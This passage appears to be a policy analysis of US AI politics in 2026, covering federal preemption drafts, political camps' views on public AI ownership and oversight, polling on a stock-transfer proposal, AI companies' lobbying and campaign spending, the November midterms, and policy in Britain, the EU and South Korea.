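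Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June, would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against a three-year freeze. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, called three years "a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but keep deepfakes, fraud and children's safety under state control.

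Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may now proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, so they will need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. If he vetoed the bill and every member voted, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats have won at least 259 House seats. Neither Fiefia nor the privacy group's director, Alan Butler, expects a comprehensive law within a year. New York's fines will take effect two days before the new Congress begins.

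## How political camps have responded

Views on these proposals often cut across party lines. Trump and Sanders both like the idea of a public stake in AI companies, and a Republican legislator in Utah has fought the White House over safety rules. The table lists each camp's usual position.

| Camp | Sharing wealth | Funding resilience | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive left | Public ownership of half the large AI companies, and taxes on AI use | Seldom a campaign theme | A ban on superintelligence |
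| Centre-left | A fund for workers that AI companies pay into | Protect the budget for cyber defence | National standards, audits and liability |
| Trade unions | Higher pay and shorter hours through bargaining | Protect public employees' jobs | A say over how employers use AI |
| Trump administration | Small public stakes and accounts for children | Cuts in 2025, some rehiring in 2026 | Voluntary testing |
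| Populist right | Open to public stakes, and worried about layoffs | Seldom a campaign theme | Compulsory testing and liability |
| Free-market right | Private accounts, but no government shareholdings | Wary of new spending | One light national rule |
| Technology investors | Divided | Generally favour private security tools | One light national rule |
| Campaigners for a halt | A secondary issue | Inadequate against superintelligence | An international ban |

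### Who wants the public to own shares

Trump told reporters in June that a stake in AI companies would be almost "a partnership with the American public" and would make people rich, Axios reported. Vice President JD Vance indicated the same month that the White House would support owning AI stock, according to Schena. Sanders wants the shares partly for their voting rights, so he and Trump agree on less than it seems. A donated 5% stake, like the one OpenAI reportedly discussed, would carry almost no control over the companies.

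Other progressives would rely on taxes. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, have proposed taxing the use of AI to pay for jobs programmes, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund, the nearest centre-left equivalent, would take money from AI companies without changing who owns them.

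The free-market right opposes government shareholding but has few objections to private accounts. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who led the 2025 push to freeze state AI laws, also sponsored a bill that became the basis for Trump Accounts. Anthropic's plan to open those accounts to adults may therefore be the easiest wealth-sharing proposal for both parties to accept, though it would do the least for someone who loses a job in the next few years.

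Investors who agree about regulation disagree about redistribution. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm is one of the largest investors in AI, wrote in a 2023 manifesto that a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income". In October 2025 Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, suggested that the federal government take a 10% stake in every public company, including those outside AI.

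Unions mainly want workers to share the gains before anyone loses a job. Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, demanded a 32-hour week with no loss of pay during his union's 2023 strike. OpenAI now suggests incentives for employers to test the same idea, whereas Fain wanted it in a contract. Liz Shuler, who leads the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, rejects the claim that the country must choose between competing abroad and respecting workers' rights. The Teamsters have tried to protect particular jobs, and twice persuaded California's legislature to pass bills requiring a human driver in heavy self-driving lorries, but the governor vetoed both.

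### Few people campaign for resilience

No camp openly opposes protecting hospitals and waterworks, but few politicians make it a priority. Voters rarely notice an attack that fails, and the money to prevent it has to come from elsewhere in the budget.

The dispute is mostly about budgets for existing agencies. Elissa Slotkin and other Democrats have attacked cuts to the cyber-defence agency CISA, and federal employee unions sued over mass dismissals across the government. Some Republicans want more done too. Andrew Garbarino, a Republican congressman from New York, told MeriTalk in *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* that the two parties should work together to protect federal systems and critical infrastructure, and that defenders need advanced AI tools to find flaws before attackers do.

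The public seems to share the worry. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 73% of Americans, including majorities in every partisan group, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Campaigners for a halt have a deeper objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. If they are right, nobody would survive such a system to receive a public dividend, and stockpiles and software patches can help only against weaker systems.

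### Oversight divides both parties

Trump recently wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", MeriTalk reports, and he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Many of his allies disagree. Josh Hawley has proposed mandatory testing and new liability for developers, and he joined a Democrat, Mark Warner, on a bill that would make employers report layoffs caused by AI. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports building it. Susan Rice, who held senior posts under Barack Obama and Joe Biden, signed it too.

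Republican voters are also uneasy about unregulated AI. Dean Ball, lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, said that most of them "are not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome", according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). The same story reported that Trump's voters were more optimistic about AI than Kamala Harris's, but still doubted that the industry should develop it without government safeguards.

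Democrats want stricter rules for companies but disagree about which ones. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona congresswoman, wants the new Congress to begin with "a pause on advanced AI development" and a ban on superintelligence, to which Casar replied "Yes!" Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's senator-elect, prefers an independent agency with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. Jimmy Panetta, a California congressman re-elected with help from technology investors, stresses "preserving American innovation and competitiveness", according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

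Progressives and AI safety campaigners sometimes end up on opposite sides of an election. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that a group tied to Anthropic spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee defeat a progressive challenger, Nida Allam, in North Carolina's Democratic primary. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and promises federal AI standards. Casar also wants strict standards, but he has asked all Democrats to refuse money from AI billionaires.

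### What seven in ten Americans agreed to

The most quoted figure in this debate is that about seven in ten Americans want AI companies to hand over half their stock. It comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which the polling company ran as its own project among 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. The question described a bill that would make AI companies hand 50% of their shares to a publicly owned fund. Half of the respondents read that "a Senator" had proposed it, and the other half read that Sanders had.

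Poll questions about similar ideas have produced very different results. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) let people choose as many policies as they liked from a list. In August 2025, soon after the government took its stake in Intel, The Washington Times (2025) reported on a poll by PUP Research. Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) came out the same week.

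| Poll | Respondents | What the pollster asked about | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 18–19 June 2026 | 849 adults | The 50% transfer, proposed by "a Senator" | 69% |
| Verasight, 18–19 June 2026 | 841 adults | The 50% transfer, proposed by Sanders | 64% |
| Verasight, 3–8 June 2026 | About 1,000 adults | A list of AI policies, on which a tax that pays a dividend came first | 39.9% |
| PUP Research, August 2025 | 600 people | Government stakes in companies | 71% |
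| Napolitan News Service, August 2025 | Voters | Whether "significant" government ownership of a private company is appropriate | 23% |

Of the 69% who supported the stock transfer, only 21 percentage points were strong support, and the other 48 were people who supported it "somewhat". Respondents couldn't answer "not sure" to this question. When Verasight offered that option in the same survey, on whether the government or AI companies should have the final say in safety disputes, 35% chose it. If a third of the people who saw the stock question had no real opinion, and they split like everyone else, then about 46% of respondents both had a real opinion and supported the transfer.

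Naming Sanders made little difference overall. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it, a drop that could be chance because each half of the sample has a margin of error of about four points. Among Republicans, however, support fell from 59% to 48%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). That fall is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce in groups of that size, but naming a left-wing senator would be expected to lower Republican support. Without the name, 82% of Democrats and 77% of independents were in favour.

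The June question also didn't mention any drawbacks, such as losses in people's retirement accounts or slower investment in AI. Support for safety rules seems to hold up when a poll mentions a drawback, at least a vague one. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Respondents didn't have to say how much of a slowdown they would accept.

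Economic help is somewhat less popular when the proposal includes a tax to fund it. Working Families Power, a progressive group, commissioned a poll of 2,511 working-class registered voters, with extra respondents in swing districts, according to The New Republic's *Democrats Are Missing a Huge Opportunity to Win Working-Class Voters*. Free training for displaced workers had 84% support. Taxing large companies that replace workers with AI, to create a fund for the unemployed, had 69%, the lowest of any policy in the poll. That is still a large majority, but the group campaigns for policies like these and the sample left out better-off voters.

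A better test would give people the arguments on both sides before asking for their view. The University of Maryland did this in a poll on a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, but 74% supported it in the end. A similar poll on the stock transfer would show whether its supporters had thought about falling share prices or the risks of political control.

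The public agrees more widely about oversight than about ownership. In Verasight's June survey, 81% supported letting the federal government block an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk", including 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans. On the stock transfer, the parties differed by 23 points even when the question didn't mention Sanders. Their different concerns about AI may explain this. In the ABC poll, 66% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of AI increasing economic inequality, while majorities of both worried about hacking. But every AI system poses some risk, so the 81% figure reveals little about how dangerous respondents think a model should be before officials can block it.

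### Are the companies' papers advertising?

In the June survey, 43% of Americans thought that AI companies' proposals for regulating themselves were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15% thought they were meant to do both equally, and a third were unsure.

Salvaggio criticises OpenAI's April paper in more detail. Three of its proposals would help OpenAI sell more of its product. The paper proposes helping workers start companies by letting AI handle the paperwork, which Salvaggio calls a product pitch. It also proposes a "Right to AI", under which governments would help pay for access to the technology, and calls for governments to speed up the construction of power supplies for data centres.

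The companies' proposals would cost them money, which is unusual if they are meant as advertising. OpenAI supports raising taxes on corporate profits and capital gains, and Anthropic would let an agency block its models and fine it in proportion to its worldwide revenue. Anthropic also writes in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it is willing to help fund its economic proposals, and that voluntary action by companies cannot replace a government response "that holds companies to the same standard".

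That reply is stronger for the blocking power Anthropic proposes than for the taxes OpenAI proposes. Fortune (2026) described the leading AI start-ups as "massively unprofitable", and a company with no profit pays no profit tax. The subsidies would help OpenAI immediately, while the higher profit tax might not cost it anything for years. Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to its current models, but they would also apply to its rivals, some of which would find the compliance costs harder to bear.

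A company's response to an actual bill is better evidence of its position than a policy paper. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, lobbied the governor to veto it, and pushed to weaken parts of the EU AI Act, according to Salvaggio. It has since supported some state safety laws by name. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the weaker law that California eventually passed. Anthropic's record fits its proposals better than OpenAI's does, although neither company asked for SB 1047 in its original form.

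A company can benefit from a proposal that is also good for the public. OpenAI's wish for cheap electricity for its data centres does not make a public wealth fund a bad idea. It makes sense to judge each proposal separately and be most careful with those that would bring OpenAI customers or exempt it from stricter rules.

### Grants and campaign money

AI companies and their executives have paid for research on these questions and for election campaigns.

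| Source of the money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits | 14 independent policy projects |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | $25 million | Leading the Future, which supports candidates who favour light regulation |
| Anthropic | About $40 million | Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stricter oversight |
| Anthropic | $200 million pledged | Research on economic policies |
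| Anthropic | $150 million pledged | A fellowship programme for people early in their careers |

Brockman's donation was 25 times as large as all of OpenAI's cash grants. He gave the money personally, so it is not direct evidence of the company's policy, but OpenAI's employees treated it as reflecting on them. After they protested, Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic's research pledge is five times as large as its political donation, but it is still a pledge, while the campaign money is already spent or available to spend.

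OpenAI gave grants to organisations with very different views. The recipients include the Tax Foundation, which favours simple taxes that don't distort investment, the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute, and a commission run jointly by the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute. OpenAI is also paying the European Centre for International Political Economy to compare employee ownership, pension funds and social wealth funds. This range makes it hard to argue that OpenAI is paying for a single answer. But OpenAI chose the questions, and none of the 14 projects, as it describes them, would design a power to block a model's release. Researchers who hope for another grant may also hesitate to criticise the company.

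Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz also fund Leading the Future. The group raised $125 million and Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Leading the Future (2025) describes its goal as a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework". Meta started a separate group to oppose state regulation.

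The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the June primary, but the industry's victory mobilised AI safety supporters, and Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the named donors to Leading the Future, later said he would not give again.

NDTV Profit reports wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future, the industry's group, and for 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. These figures overstate the industry group's success because many of its candidates had safe seats. Some of the winners may also vote against its donors' wishes. After the group spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor of Florida, he came out in favour of state AI regulation.

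Both groups largely stayed out of contested general elections, which received only 5% of their direct spending, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Candidates might reasonably have wanted to avoid the money. In a poll reported in Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*, about three quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support someone funded by AI companies' political groups. An advocacy group that supports strong AI regulation co-sponsored the poll.

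### What the November elections changed

Voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Sixty-five per cent of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. However, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that AI did not decide the election, except in some local races and ballot measures. Voters were clearest on data centres, which 43 cities voted to restrict.

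Democrats can start investigating companies in January without Trump's agreement. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. With a majority, they can subpoena any company that refuses. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Congress will also question CAISI about its staffing and independence. Hearings could reveal test results that no current law requires companies to publish, but they cannot take a dangerous model off the market.

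New oversight laws are more likely than before, though still doubtful. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would let people sue developers over harm caused by their AI systems. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved. He thinks Trump might sign it, because the defeat could turn him against the advisers who opposed regulation.

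That prediction depends heavily on Trump changing his mind, but he has continued to praise superintelligence since the election. National Law Review is more cautious, expecting vetoes, filibusters and disagreements among Democrats to stop many bills before 2028. It considers narrower measures, such as protecting children online, most likely to pass. Democrats might do better by attaching safety rules to a bill that Trump needs, such as the yearly defence authorisation. The election has at least made Congress much less likely to override state laws, since most Democrats want federal rules to be a minimum.

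Taxes on AI will also get more attention. Democratic leaders on the tax-writing committees want to tax AI and data centres and roll back a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment immediately. Budget reconciliation would let them avoid a filibuster but not a veto. Sanders will have to reintroduce his bill, and its compulsory transfer is unlikely to become law while Trump is president. A small fund of donated shares is more plausible, because Trump has shown interest in one and would probably need Congress's permission to hold the shares.

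Resilience funding may make progress soonest, because Congress has to pass spending bills anyway and Democrats can use them to resist further cuts to CISA. The bills still need Republican votes and Trump's signature, but cyber defence is one of the few AI issues on which members of both parties already say they want to act.

### Britain, the European Union and South Korea

British parties have largely agreed on a public body that tests AI models but cannot block them. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created it in 2023, and Labour kept it. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour went further and promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It had not introduced a bill to do this by the end of 2025, when more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties backed a campaign for binding rules.

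Sharing AI's wealth has been a smaller issue in Britain. In January 2026 Jason Stockwood, the investment minister, told the Financial Times that the country might need some form of basic income, along with retraining, for people whose industries disappear. That was his own view and not government policy.

In the European Union, politicians from most of the main parties supported strict oversight early. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Plans for sharing AI's gains are much less developed. OpenAI, which had earlier lobbied to weaken European oversight, will pay the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, to propose principles for such plans.

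South Korea has argued more about ownership than about safety rules. Its AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 with almost no opposition, perhaps because its penalties are light. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the law took effect in January 2026.

Public ownership caused a much bigger dispute. In March 2025 Lee Jae-myung, then leader of the opposition Democratic Party, imagined a Korean company as successful as Nvidia in which the public owned 30%, and suggested that the country might then depend less on taxes. Conservatives accused him of socialism, much as American critics accuse Sanders. Lee won the presidency three months later, but his government instead set up a fund of 150 trillion won, about $100 billion, to invest in AI, chips and other advanced industries, and planned to open part of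 it to ordinary savers. People would have to invest their own money, so those without savings would get nothing directly.

South Korean unions have focused on robots. In January 2026, Hyundai Motor's union said it would not allow any new humanoid robots into the company's factories without an agreement between workers and management.
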